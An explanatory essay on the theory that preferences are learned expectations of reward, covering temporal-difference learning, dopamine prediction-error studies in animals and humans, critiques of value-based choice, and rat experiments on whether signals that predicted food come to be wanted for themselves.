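# Preferences as learned expectations of reward, and why they change over a lifetime

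## What does it mean to say that preferences are expectations of reward?

Animals and people want things that do nothing for them directly. One explanation comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal or a computer program can learn what to do from a signal that marks outcomes as good or bad. On this account, the brain learns from experience how much reward tends to follow from a situation or a thing, and to prefer something is largely to expect reward from it. A few outcomes, such as food when hungry, are rewarding without this learning, but people want most other things because their brains have learned to expect reward from them. *Human preferences as RL critic values* (Herd, 2023) goes further and suggests that when people speak of their values, the word may mean almost exactly what it means in reinforcement learning, an estimate of future reward.

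Suppose a woman spends three years of evenings and most of her weekends studying for an accountancy qualification. The certificate will not feed her or keep her warm, but she wants it because she expects it to lead to better pay, her parents' approval, and a way out of a job that bores her. Those outcomes are the rewards, and they come later or not at all. The certificate's value to her in the meantime is her forecast of those rewards. The forecast can be wrong, as when her new employer pays less than she had hoped, and in reinforcement learning the size of that error drives the learning.

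### Reward and value

A primary reward is an outcome that the brain treats as good without having learned to. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) gives food, water and sexual partners as examples, and pain as a negative one. He notes that how attractive these rewards are depends on the state of the body, so food attracts a hungry person more than one who has just eaten well.

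Beyond bodily needs, researchers disagree about the list. Rigoli adds social contact and curiosity. Very young children seek bonding and shared attention with adults in every culture that researchers have investigated, and they chase novelty when it brings them nothing else. Herd, answering a comment on his essay, wrote that he had looked for hard evidence that curiosity and social approval are primary rewards rather than learned ones, and had not found any. Approval tends to go along with food, water and shelter, he pointed out, so people could learn to value it for what comes with it. The children's behaviour makes Rigoli's reading the more natural one, but an infant has had a good many meals from the people whose company it seeks. For the accountant the difference is real. If approval is a primary reward, her parents' pleasure is part of what she is working for; if it is learned, it is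 one more forecast, and the chain runs on to something else. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, treat the origin of the reward function in living things as an open problem. (A reward function is the rule that gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it is.)

Learned value is the reward that a person or animal has learned to expect, now and later, from a state or a thing. A "state" is the situation as the learner represents it. Rigoli illustrates the difference between reward and value with someone in a kitchen who believes that opening the fridge will lead to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The chocolate has a reward of 10 and the fridge itself has a reward of 0, but opening the fridge has an expected value of 9. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, makes the same distinction between the intrinsic reward of outcomes and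 the instrumental expected value of actions, though she argues that neither captures everything a person values.

The forecast also depends on what the person will do later. An accountant who will never apply for another job can expect little extra pay from the certificate. Theorists call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and a value always assumes a particular policy.

Then there is time. Reinforcement learning usually shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, here written g, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the expected total

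r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after it, and so on. With g = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 10 if it comes on the next step, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. Small differences in g matter a great deal over long stretches. If a step is a month and the accountant's reward of 10 arrives in the thirty-sixth month, it is worth about 0.25 to her today at g = 0.9 and about 7 at g = 0.99. Nobody gives up weekends for 0.25. Either she discounts very gently, or something closer than the final reward keeps her going.

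### How value spreads backwards

The standard rule for learning such forecasts is the temporal-difference rule. Sutton and Barto, in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, give its simplest version. After each step from one state to the next,

V(s) becomes V(s) + a[r + gV(s′) − V(s)]

- s is the state that the learner has just left, and s′ is the state that it has just entered.
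- V(s) and V(s′) are its current estimates of the value of those states.
- r is the reward that came with the step.
- g is the discount factor.
- a is the learning rate, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, which sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

The quantity in the brackets is the prediction error. It is the difference between the reward the learner expected and the combination of the reward on this step and the new forecast of reward still to come. If things turn out better than expected, the error is positive and V(s) rises, and if they turn out worse, V(s) falls. A large reward that the learner fully expected produces no error, so V(s) doesn't change.

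A temporal-difference learner corrects an earlier estimate with a later one, so it can learn before the outcome is known. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a drive home, in which the learner predicts minutes instead of reward. A driver leaves the highway expecting to need another 15 minutes, then gets stuck behind a truck. Ten minutes later he is still behind it and expects to need 10 more. That makes 20 minutes in total, 5 more than he first estimated, and the rule corrects the first estimate immediately. A method that waits for the outcome would use the true figure, 23 minutes, but could make the correction only once he got home.

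The same feature lets value spread from a state to the states that lead to it. In a simple example, a learner always goes from state A to state B without reward, then from B to a reward of 1, which ends the trial. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and every value starts at 0.

| Trial | Prediction error on leaving A | V(A) afterwards | Prediction error on leaving B | V(B) afterwards |
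|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial, the learner moves from A to B. It doesn't yet expect any reward at B, so V(A) stays at 0. The reward that follows is completely unexpected and moves V(B) halfway from 0 to 1. On the second trial, B already has some value, so arriving there is better than expected by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and V(A) rises by half of that. With more trials, V(B) approaches 1 and V(A) approaches 0.9, the same reward discounted by one step. A becomes valuable even though leaving it only ever leads to B. The accountant's good mood after passing an exam can be explained in the same way, with the passed exam as A and the certificate as B.

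Suppose the reward stops after the third trial. On the fourth, the learner passes through A before finding out that the reward is gone, so V(A) still rises, to about 0.62. V(B) then drops to about 0.44. On the fifth trial, V(A) starts to fall too. If the reward never returns, both values shrink towards 0. Psychologists use the term extinction for this decline of a learned response when its reward stops.

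That lag occurs because the learner stores V(A) as a cached value, a single quantity with no record of which outcome produced it. The alternative, model-based evaluation, is to work out a thing's value at the time of choice by predicting what it will lead to. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone who wants chocolate pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket, hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate there, and takes the keys out again. A learner with only cached values would have to make the trip and come home without chocolate, perhaps several times, before the keys lost their appeal.

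The temporal-difference rule estimates values but does not choose actions. Many reinforcement learning systems therefore pair a critic, which estimates value, with an actor, which selects actions. The critic's prediction errors train the actor, so that an action becomes more likely if things then go better than expected and less likely if they go worse. In Herd's account, when people think ahead before acting, the critic also rates the imagined outcome, and that rating guides the choice directly. But a habitual action can be over before the critic plays any part, if it plays one at all.

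### Herd's thesis and Sotala's definition

Herd proposes that all human decision-making uses this machinery, even decisions about very abstract things. When a person says that she values freedom, her concept of freedom would set off the same kind of learned signal that a light sets off in a mouse when food reliably follows it. The proposal also covers preferences that nobody would call values, such as wanting to finish one function in a piece of software because the whole program needs it. Herd suggests that all of these may lie on a single continuum, differing in how much value the critic gives them and in which contexts. He argues that a brain should work this way because people seldom follow a plan in thought all the way to a material reward. They look a few steps ahead, as a player does in a board game, and rely on the critic to estimate the value of what would follow.

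He acknowledges that the human case is an extrapolation. Most of the high-quality evidence, chiefly recordings of dopamine activity, comes from animals making short and easy predictions, such as when a light comes on exactly three seconds before a food pellet. The human data are much less precise, and there are no direct data on how the critic works in complex or abstract domains. A certificate that takes three years to earn is far removed from the animal experiments, and a concept like freedom is even further. The temporal-difference rule doesn't limit the length of the chain of predictions, but that does not show that brains can learn over such long chains.

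If the concept of freedom were enough to produce a reward signal, daydreaming would be as rewarding as acting, so the thesis also has to explain why people don't just sit and think about nice things. Herd answers that the critic can learn to tell an idle thought from a plan that is likely to work, because someone who spends the afternoon dreaming of fresh meat is very hungry by evening. One commenter on the essay doubted that this would hold without a firm anchor in basic survival needs, since an open-ended critic seemed to him too easy to short-circuit. Herd's answer works well for meat but less well for freedom. His example for freedom is a person who argues with strangers on the internet for months and ends up without a job or money, and the critic learns less from a consequence that takes months to arrive than from hunger the same evening.

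The thesis is compatible with people wanting things other than their own pleasure. Yudkowsky answers the claim that a mother helps her son only for her own happiness with the example of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The evaluation takes place in her head, but she is evaluating a future in which her son is alive. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, makes a compatible distinction when he identifies desires with the learned value function rather than the reward function. In his account, desires are about things in the world as the person understands it, and learning keeps adjusting them to fit the rewards the person receives.

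Some years before Herd, Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, defined human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. He wanted a definition that a machine could use to learn what people care about, and he thought a ranking of options was not enough because it doesn't explain the reasons for the ranking or how it changes. In his account, if a single action leads from each of four different situations to a fifth that brings reward, an organism should learn to group the four under a common concept. Sotala found support in a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, screens that looked different but had a similar value ended up close together in the program's internal representation. This result shows that a reinforcement learner can form such concepts, but it doesn't establish whether people form theirs in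 the same way.

Sotala suggests that in people, the value of a concept shows up at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with it. This feeling varies with context, and it spreads. A person afraid of snakes turns down a trip to the zoo, then grows anxious about any occasion when someone might invite him to one, and then about whatever might lead to such an occasion. Dread moves back along that chain much as value moved from B to A. Sotala acknowledges that wanting, the motivation to get a thing, does not always match liking, the pleasure of having it. He ties human values mainly to liking, though only as a preliminary conjecture. He also concedes that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

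Sotala's definition includes the claim that people come to value these concepts *for their own sake*. Herd's definition does not require this claim, and an estimate of future reward does not by itself imply it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

A thing has instrumental value as a means to something else and terminal value as an end in itself. In Yudkowsky's example, a man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he believed it would kill her, he would try just as hard to keep it from her. His wish to save her life does not depend on a further result in this way. Rigoli restates the distinction in terms of the reward function, which assigns a nonzero number to an end and zero to something that is only a means. Something can be both, such as running for a person who enjoys it and also does it for her health.

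People are not good at telling which of their values are ends and which are only means. Yudkowsky observes that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of belief, although the wish to ban guns usually rests on a view about what a ban would do to crime. He adds that people probably do not even store the whole history of how their values arose. A cached value would be similar, since one cannot tell from the number 0.45 that A matters only because of B.

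Three claims are easy to confuse: that preferences are learned from reward, that they are estimates of reward, and that things people learn to value as means become ends in themselves. Any one could be true while the others are false, so evidence for one does not by itself support the others.

The claim that preferences are learned from reward is about how they arose. Byrnes makes a strong version of this claim in his *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, where he traces all human desires, including compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to innate drives. We can test the claim by changing the rewards an animal or a person receives and seeing whether their preferences change too. But such a change would not show that the brain stores a forecast of reward. A learner can repeat whatever it was doing before a reward came without ever estimating a value, so it can learn preferences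 from reward without forming expectations.

The claim that preferences are estimates of reward is about what preferences are now, however they formed. If it is true, how strongly a person wants something should change with the size, likelihood and delay of the reward they expect from it. A person can form such an estimate without having been rewarded by the thing before. For example, a friend's description of a restaurant can be enough to make someone want to eat there. Evidence that the brain computes these estimates would not prove that a preference is the same thing as an estimate, and some critics deny that it is.

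The claim that means become ends is stronger, and the temporal-difference rule alone does not imply it. In the worked example, V(A) depends on V(B) and V(B) depends on the reward, so both fall toward zero when the reward stops for good. Suppose the accountant is now retired and rich, with nobody left to impress, but still cares very much about her professional standing. Perhaps her estimate of its value has been slow to adjust to her new circumstances. Or perhaps standing has become an acquired reward, something once neutral that she now pursues as an end, in which case learning has changed her reward function as well as her forecasts. Sotala's scheme allows some concepts to keep their value after the original source of reward has gone, and others to lose their appeal.

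Watching what a person or animal works for doesn't show whether they want it for itself or for a reward they expect to follow. Rats will press a lever to see a light that used to come before food. The light is a conditioned reinforcer, a signal that an animal will work for because it was once paired with reward. Rigoli points out that the rats may press because they still expect the food. An experimenter can check by devaluation, which means making the food unattractive after the learning is over and then seeing whether the rats still work for the light. If they do, they are not pressing to get the food. They may still be acting on a cached value, one stored from earlier learning and not yet updated, and to rule that out the experimenter has to find out how long they keep wanting the light.

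## Does the brain learn values in this way?

The best evidence that the brain learns values in this way comes from recordings of single nerve cells in monkeys. These cells sit in the midbrain and release dopamine, a chemical messenger, into regions that deal with motivation and action, such as the striatum and the frontal cortex. By the 1990s researchers had several reasons to connect dopamine with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong its effects. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways that carry it, often in preference to food or sex, and animals given drugs that block its receptors are slower to learn to press a bar for a food pellet. But these findings did not show what the cells were signalling from moment to moment. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the temporal-difference rule with recordings that Schultz's group had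 made over the previous decade.

### The juice and the light

In one task, a monkey got a little fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey was reaching for the lever as soon as the light came on. The neurons now fired at the light and no longer reacted to the juice, though the juice was the same.

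When the juice didn't come, the neurons' firing dropped well below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. In the example that Schultz and colleagues plot, the monkey had lost its juice by making a mistake. The drop came more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice should arrive. Schultz's group also delivered the juice half a second early or late, and in both cases the neurons again fired a burst when it arrived.

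A neuron that responded to anything pleasant would have gone on responding to the juice. A neuron whose firing follows the prediction error should behave as these did. That error is the reward now, plus the new forecast, minus the old one. If the juice is worth 1 and we ignore discounting, the temporal-difference rule gives these errors:

| Moment | Reward now | New forecast | Old forecast | Prediction error | Dopamine neurons |
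|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice arrives, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Juice fails to arrive, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Drop |

The old forecast is 0 when the light comes on because the monkey cannot tell when the next light is coming. If another signal reliably came before the light, the burst should move back to that signal. Schultz and colleagues simulated two signals followed by a reward, and the model's error moved to the earlier signal. They also predicted that if an experimenter left out the second signal, firing would dip when that signal was due.

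Behaviour fits the same idea. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, even though food follows it every time. Psychologists call this blocking. Learning from prediction errors explains it, because the light already predicts the food and so there is no error to learn from. An animal that counted how often two things occurred together would learn about the sound.

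The dopamine signal doesn't distinguish a morsel of apple from a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal guided by this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty, and they expected other parts of the brain to keep track of which reward had arrived. A later review, *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015), describes a similar division of labour, in which dopamine neurons send a global signal and particular neurons in the striatum, the amygdala and the frontal cortex send more selective ones.

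The signal also reflects error rather than value. *Imaging Valuation Models in Human Choice* (Montague, King-Casas and Cohen, 2006) describes the values in a reinforcement learning model as silent, stored numbers that an experimenter can infer only from what the learner does. The monkey recordings are strong evidence that something in the brain computes a prediction error. They are less direct evidence of a stored forecast, which is inferred because a prediction error can't be computed without one.

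### What else could dopamine be signalling?

Even in 1997, some findings did not fit the theory. Dopamine neurons also fire in response to new things that have never led to reward, although most of these responses fade after a few presentations. The neurons mostly do not respond to unpleasant events, such as a puff of air to the hand, so the brain may need another signal if it learns to expect harm in the same way.

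A more serious rival theory reverses the direction of learning. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong and colleagues (2022) proposed that when something important happens, an animal works backwards to what probably caused it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. They measured dopamine release in mice and argued that their theory fitted the results better than the temporal-difference rule did.

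Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the two accounts against each other in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Mice learned that an odour predicted a reward, and then the experimenters gave them extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in anticipation after the odour, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When another signal announced the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. A temporal-difference learner would show the same pattern if it treated the gap between trials as a state with its own value. Unannounced rewards make waiting more valuable, so the odour is less of an improvement on waiting. The backward-looking account did not produce this pattern.

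The result favours the older theory, but a temporal-difference model can fit many findings if the modeller is free to choose its states. Qian and colleagues partly answered this objection by training artificial neural networks on the task with temporal-difference learning. The networks developed states much like the ones the researchers had designed by hand.

Some dopamine seems to help form habits without any forecast of reward. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to choose a side according to a sound and measured dopamine at the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. The dopamine there followed how unexpected the mouse's movement was, whatever reward it brought. Such a signal strengthens whatever the animal usually does in a given situation. The mouse still needed the ordinary reward signal to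 learn which side was rewarded, but the movement signal could help to fix the choice once the mouse was making it regularly. Similarly, a person who orders the same lunch every day may expect to enjoy it more than the alternatives, or may order it only out of habit.

### Money, love and abstract pictures

Researchers can rarely record from single dopamine neurons in people, so most human studies use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen and cannot show which chemical is involved. Montague and colleagues reviewed experiments with juice, money, art, branded goods, jokes and pictures of romantic partners. These rewards repeatedly activated the same few regions, mainly the ventral striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex on the underside of the frontal lobes, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in their lower middle. In an experiment on soft drinks, the response in the ventromedial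 prefrontal cortex rose with people's preferences even though the drinks' sugar and caffeine content stayed the same. The social rewards in the review include love and trust, which are similar, but not identical, to the parental approval the accountant hoped for.

Overlap of this kind is weak evidence, because a region that responds to both juice and money contains a huge number of neurons, and different ones may respond to each. Researchers test the theory more directly by fitting a reinforcement learning model to a person's choices, calculating the model's prediction error on each trial, and looking for brain activity that rises and falls with it. They find such activity in the striatum, one of the regions that receive signals from dopamine neurons.

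The theory predicts that adults will respond to money, because it has brought them food and comfort for most of their lives. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) tested an outcome with no such history. They scanned the brains of 32 volunteers, aged 18 to 40, who had to learn by trial and error which choices led to success. Success sometimes brought points and sometimes a fractal, an intricate abstract picture that the volunteers knew only as the "goal" for that trial. The goal picture changed from trial to trial, so it could not acquire value by coming before a reward.

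The volunteers learned from the pictures, though less well than from points, and the pictures produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. These signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex had been more active as the volunteer took in the goal. Molinaro and Collins point out in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems for goal achievement* that the evidence is weaker in the dorsomedial part of the striatum, where the prediction error for the goal pictures did not reach statistical significance. Comparisons across the whole brain found no difference between pictures and points, but that doesn't show that the signals were equally strong.

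Molinaro and Collins repeated the behavioural part online with students. In each block, the students saw six images and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.33. In the first experiment, 90 students got new goal pictures on every trial, and their accuracy averaged 0.79 with points and 0.65 with pictures. A second experiment kept the same two pictures throughout, and its 93 students averaged 0.79 with points and 0.76 with pictures. The gap was much smaller but still statistically significant. Students almost always recognised the goal picture when it appeared, so missed feedback explains little of the difference.

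Keeping a new goal in mind seems to use up some of the capacity that learning needs. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) varied the number of goal pictures in a block from one to four, and the 54 participants learned less well as the number rose. In another experiment, with 51 participants, the goals were simple coloured shapes. In some blocks a single feature identified the goals; for example, every filled shape was a goal. In others the participants had to remember a combination of shape, colour and fill. They learned better with the single-feature rule, even though they saw each goal equally often in both kinds of block. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people first hold a goal in working memory, then reduce it to a rule they can apply without effort. This is a claim about behaviour, and they leave open how the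 brain would do it.

These experiments support part of the view that people's abstract preferences use the same brain machinery as an animal's appetite for juice. People can learn which choices to make from a picture with no material worth, and this learning probably uses some of the same circuits. But the picture's value came from an instruction. Molinaro and Collins conclude that goals are a distinct kind of reward, whose value comes from what a person is currently trying to do and not from learned associations. A defender of the learned-forecast view could reply that the volunteers had spent years being praised and paid for doing what they were told, and that success at a task already predicted reward for them. The experiments cannot settle this, because every adult volunteer has that history. Volunteers could also simply remember that the carrot goes with the left-hand key. Working memory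 did contribute to learning in these tasks, so accuracy alone cannot show that a critic was involved.

### Stored values and worked-out values

A signal that doesn't distinguish apple from juice is well suited to training cached values, which don't record the outcome either. Choosing by cached values takes very little computation, since the learner only has to look up a number for each option and take the highest. Model-based evaluation requires the learner to know what each action leads to and how likely that is, and to judge how good the outcome would be now.

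The two methods lead to different choices when a reward changes. Suppose a man eats at the same canteen every day and has learned to value its lunches at 10. He values the café across the road at 5. On Monday a colleague tells him that the canteen has a new cook and the food is now worth 2. If he works out the value of each place before he sets off, he goes to the café that day. If he relies on cached values, the warning has no effect, because only an experienced reward can change a cached value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the canteen's value falls to 9.2 after one bad lunch and about 8.5 after two, and he eats ten bad lunches before it drops below the café's.

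Despite this drawback, cached values are useful because the computation needed to look ahead grows very quickly. With three options at every step, there are 59,049 possible ten-step plans. Looking ahead also depends on having an accurate picture of the world. Suppose someone has felt worse after twenty meetings with a particular client, without knowing why, and his model of the client still predicts a pleasant hour. The cached value is the better guide here because it doesn't depend on understanding the client.

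Herd describes looking a few steps ahead and then using a stored estimate, which combines some of the benefits of both. Montague and colleagues illustrate the role of such an estimate with chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million moves a second but still could not follow every line of play to the end of the game. It needed an evaluation function, a formula that scored how good a position was. Kasparov could examine only a tiny fraction as many moves and lost by just 3.5 to 2.5, so his judgement of positions must have been very good.

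The accountant from the earlier example probably also mixes the two. She can reason that the certificate leads to a better job, but she is unlikely to work out everything the job would lead to, so she relies on the feeling that a better job is good to have. If she heard that employers had stopped caring about the certificate, the reasoned part of her preference could change that afternoon, while her satisfaction at finishing a chapter might last for some time.

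### Choosing without values

The dispute so far has been about how the brain gets its values, but Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that it routinely uses them to choose. They accept that the brain can put a value on an apple and an orange and compare the two, but deny that it usually does. A thirsty person choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to know the worth of either, and someone looking for a flat can compare the rents first and go on to the neighbourhoods only if the rents are similar. Rules like these reproduce many of the oddities in people's choices, including cases where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single scale of value could produce.

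Hayden and Niv also question the brain recordings that seem to show a common scale of value. In an early study of the orbitofrontal cortex, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. That looks more like a comparison of the two rewards than a fixed value for each. Activity that rises with value may also reflect attention or the vigour of the coming movement, since animals attend more to things they want and reach for them faster. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a common scale, their response to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should match their response to one offer of 0.10 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this test.

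Their alternative is that the brain learns directly what to do, as an actor does when trained by a critic's prediction errors. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always takes the third action. An observer who read these tendencies as values would wrongly conclude that the fourth action is worse than the third and that the second is no better than the first.

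Hayden and Niv's best human evidence is an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options brought a reward more often, and which of two others brought a punishment less often. When they later had to choose between the worse option of the rewarding pair and the better option of the punishing pair, they tended to choose the one that sometimes punished them. Someone comparing expected rewards would not do this, but someone who had learned "choose this one, avoid that one" might. The result does not rule out stored values, because people may store an option's value relative to the one it was paired with. The better of two bad options can then rank above the worse of two good ones.

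Hayden and Niv's argument weakens the idea that preferences are expectations of reward less than their paper's title suggests. They define value as the worth of a single item on a common scale, and say explicitly that they do not mean the expected total of future rewards, which is what a critic estimates. Their own example still includes a critic, and they grant that adding up different kinds of reward requires some common measure, though perhaps not a consistent one. Their argument does undermine the inference that a person who makes a choice has forecast its reward. Herd's proposal that all human decision-making uses a critic's estimates can still be true of how people learn to choose. But if an actor can prefer one action to another without storing what either is worth, it is harder to maintain that every preference is such an estimate.

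### From seconds to years

In the plotted monkey recordings, the juice was due a little over a second after the light. Three years of study is tens of millions of times longer. Schultz and colleagues wrote that it was not clear how far ahead such predictions could reach. To make their model work over even short delays, they had to assume that the brain has a separate signal for each moment after the light comes on. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over longer periods.

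Exam results and a teacher's praise could help by dividing the three years into shorter waits, but value spreads back along a sequence only with repetition. The monkey saw the light and got the juice many times, whereas most people qualify as an accountant once. The accountant's expectations must come from something else, such as earlier exams that went well or what other people have told her about accountants' pay. Drawing on earlier exams would require her brain to treat the new situation as similar to the old ones. Relying on what people have told her is closer to model-based evaluation than to anything in the monkey recordings.

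Freedom is an even harder case. The experiment with goal pictures showed that the brain can learn from an abstract outcome, but the picture appeared within seconds of the choice and the experimenter had defined exactly what counted as success. No comparable event marks the arrival of freedom, and people who value it disagree about what it is. Herd's claim about freedom therefore goes beyond the experiments in both subject matter and timescale. The experiments make it plausible that the brain could learn to expect reward from something so abstract, but they have not measured such an expectation.

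## Do animals come to want for itself what once only predicted reward?

A rat's interest in a light is a much better test of whether something wanted as a means comes to be wanted for itself than a person's desire for freedom. Freedom leads to so many things in a person's life that nobody could trace them all. But a laboratory rat has only seen a particular light when an experimenter switched it on, so the experimenter knows exactly what has followed the light and can change what follows it.

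In the standard experiment, a rat first learns to expect food after a light. The food then stops, and the rat gets two levers it has never used. One lever turns on the light. In the procedure *The amygdala* describes, the other does nothing. Rats press the lever that turns on the light more, although pressing it has never produced food, so they are not just repeating an action that food had rewarded.

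This is still weak evidence that the rats want the light for itself. They may be expecting food, as someone may keep refreshing a parcel-tracking page only because they want the parcel. Counting the presses doesn't help, because a hungrier rat would probably press more too. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter has to make the rat stop wanting the food without teaching it anything new about the light.

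### Spoiling the food

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, did this with sugar water, in three stages:

1. The rats saw a signal, and sugar water followed it.
2. The rats drank the sugar water, and the experimenters gave them lithium chloride, a salt that makes rats ill.
3. The rats got a lever that produced the signal and nothing else.

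The signal was absent from the second stage, so the rats could not connect it with being ill. They got no sugar in the third stage, so they could not learn by pressing that the lever brought something nasty. A rat that wanted the signal only as a means to sugar should have had no reason to press. The rats pressed anyway, and Rigoli takes this as proof that the signal had become valuable in itself.

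Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, ran a similar test on eleven rats with flavoured sugar pellets. Instead of a lever that does nothing, they used a stricter control, a second response that produced a signal the rats had no reason to connect with food. A general liking for lights and noises therefore could not explain a preference.

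After two to three weeks of training, one group of rats could eat the pellets in their home cages for ten minutes and then immediately received an injection of lithium chloride. The experimenters repeated this until the rats refused the pellets, which took two or three sessions. The other group got the same injections but ate the pellets on different days. In the test, about every second response switched on a signal for one second. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats responded more for the food signal than for the control signal, and the rats that had learned to refuse the pellets did not differ measurably from the other group.

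With eleven rats in all, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. In an experiment described below, Burke and colleagues also found no effect of devaluation in another twelve rats. The evidence that rats keep working for the signal is therefore stronger than the evidence that they work just as hard as before.

Burke's rats ate the pellets and fell ill in one place but worked for the signal in another, so a rat might refuse the pellets at home and still expect good ones in the test chamber. *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner* (Amaya, Stott and Smith, 2020) gives reason to take this possibility seriously. It studied rats that had come to approach and handle a lever because its appearance predicted food. Earlier studies had found that this behaviour persisted after experimenters made the food unappealing, but in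 this study, whether it weakened depended on the context in which the rats had learned to dislike the food.

### What the signal brings to mind

A light that comes before banana pellets could affect a rat in two ways. It might remind the rat of banana pellets, in which case the rat's interest in the light should depend on whether it still wants them. Or it might set off a good feeling that any food would produce, without reminding the rat of a particular food. The rat could then keep working for that feeling after it had lost its taste for banana.

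Burke and colleagues tried to create a signal that had only the first effect. They used blocking, in which an animal learns nothing about an added signal because an older one already predicts the reward. Rats first learned that one light meant banana pellets and another meant grape pellets, two flavours they liked equally. The experimenters then added a tone to the banana light and a noise to the grape light, and gave banana pellets after both.

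The tone adds no new information, because the rat already expects banana and gets it. With the noise, the rat expects grape and gets banana, so the flavour surprises it. But the two flavours are equally good, so the prediction error for value is zero. Under the temporal-difference rule, the noise should gain no value, though the rat can still learn that noise and banana go together.

The five rats given this training worked about as hard for the noise as for the fully trained banana light, and harder for either than for the tone. Burke and colleagues describe a companion experiment in which spoiling the pellets completely stopped undamaged rats from working for this kind of signal. That also makes it less likely that rats generally fail to apply what they have learned about spoiled food when working for a signal.

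Rats will work for a signal as a means to a specific food, and also for one whose food they no longer want. An ordinary signal presumably has both kinds of appeal, so devaluing the food should remove part of the signal's attraction and reduce pressing somewhat. Burke and colleagues saw no such drop. Either kind of appeal may be enough to keep a rat working at the normal rate, which would also explain why the noise did as well as the light. Or the groups may have been too small to reveal a partial loss.

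The twelve extra rats mentioned above were the controls in an experiment on the basolateral amygdala, a brain region involved in emotional learning. Another twelve rats, with damage there, learned as well as the controls that the signal meant food, and responded to it in training in the same way. But they worked no harder for that signal than for the control signal on any day of testing, whether or not illness had put them off the food. A rat can evidently learn that a signal means food without coming to want the signal. Many of the lesions spread into a neighbouring part of the amygdala, however, so it is uncertain exactly which part is responsible.

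### Further from the food

A light that has become attractive through pairing with food can make another signal attractive in turn. In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that a light predicts food. It then learns that a tone predicts the light, with no food in this second stage, and comes to respond to the tone too. Robert Rescorla, the psychologist who did much of this work, argued in *Pavlovian Second-Order Conditioning* that researchers could use the method to answer questions about learning that otherwise seemed intractable.

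Rigoli relies on a 1980 result of Rescorla's. After both stages of training, the experimenter devalued the food, either by letting the animals eat their fill or by making them ill. The animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone, even though the tone had only ever led to the light. Rigoli concludes that the tone's value no longer depended on the food at all, while the light was partly a means to food and partly an end in itself.

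The responses in this experiment were the kind animals make when they expect food, such as salivating. An animal that doesn't want the food has little reason to get ready for it, however it feels about the light. That may be why Rescorla's light lost its effect while Parkinson's signal, which the rats had to work for, kept its effect. Rigoli acknowledges that nobody had yet spoiled the food and then offered animals a lever that produced a second-order signal. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, where the food had not been spoiled, rats learned to press a lever for a second-order signal as well as for one that had come directly before food.

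The same rats would not press for a preconditioned signal. Preconditioning reverses the training order of second-order conditioning, pairing the tone with the light before the light is paired with food. In both, the tone leads to the light and the light leads to food. But in preconditioning the light had no value when it followed the tone, so it had none to pass back. This result is what we would expect if rats press for a signal because of its cached value. That explanation fits less well with Burke's finding that rats worked for a noise that should have had no cached value either, although in that case pellets had followed the noise directly.

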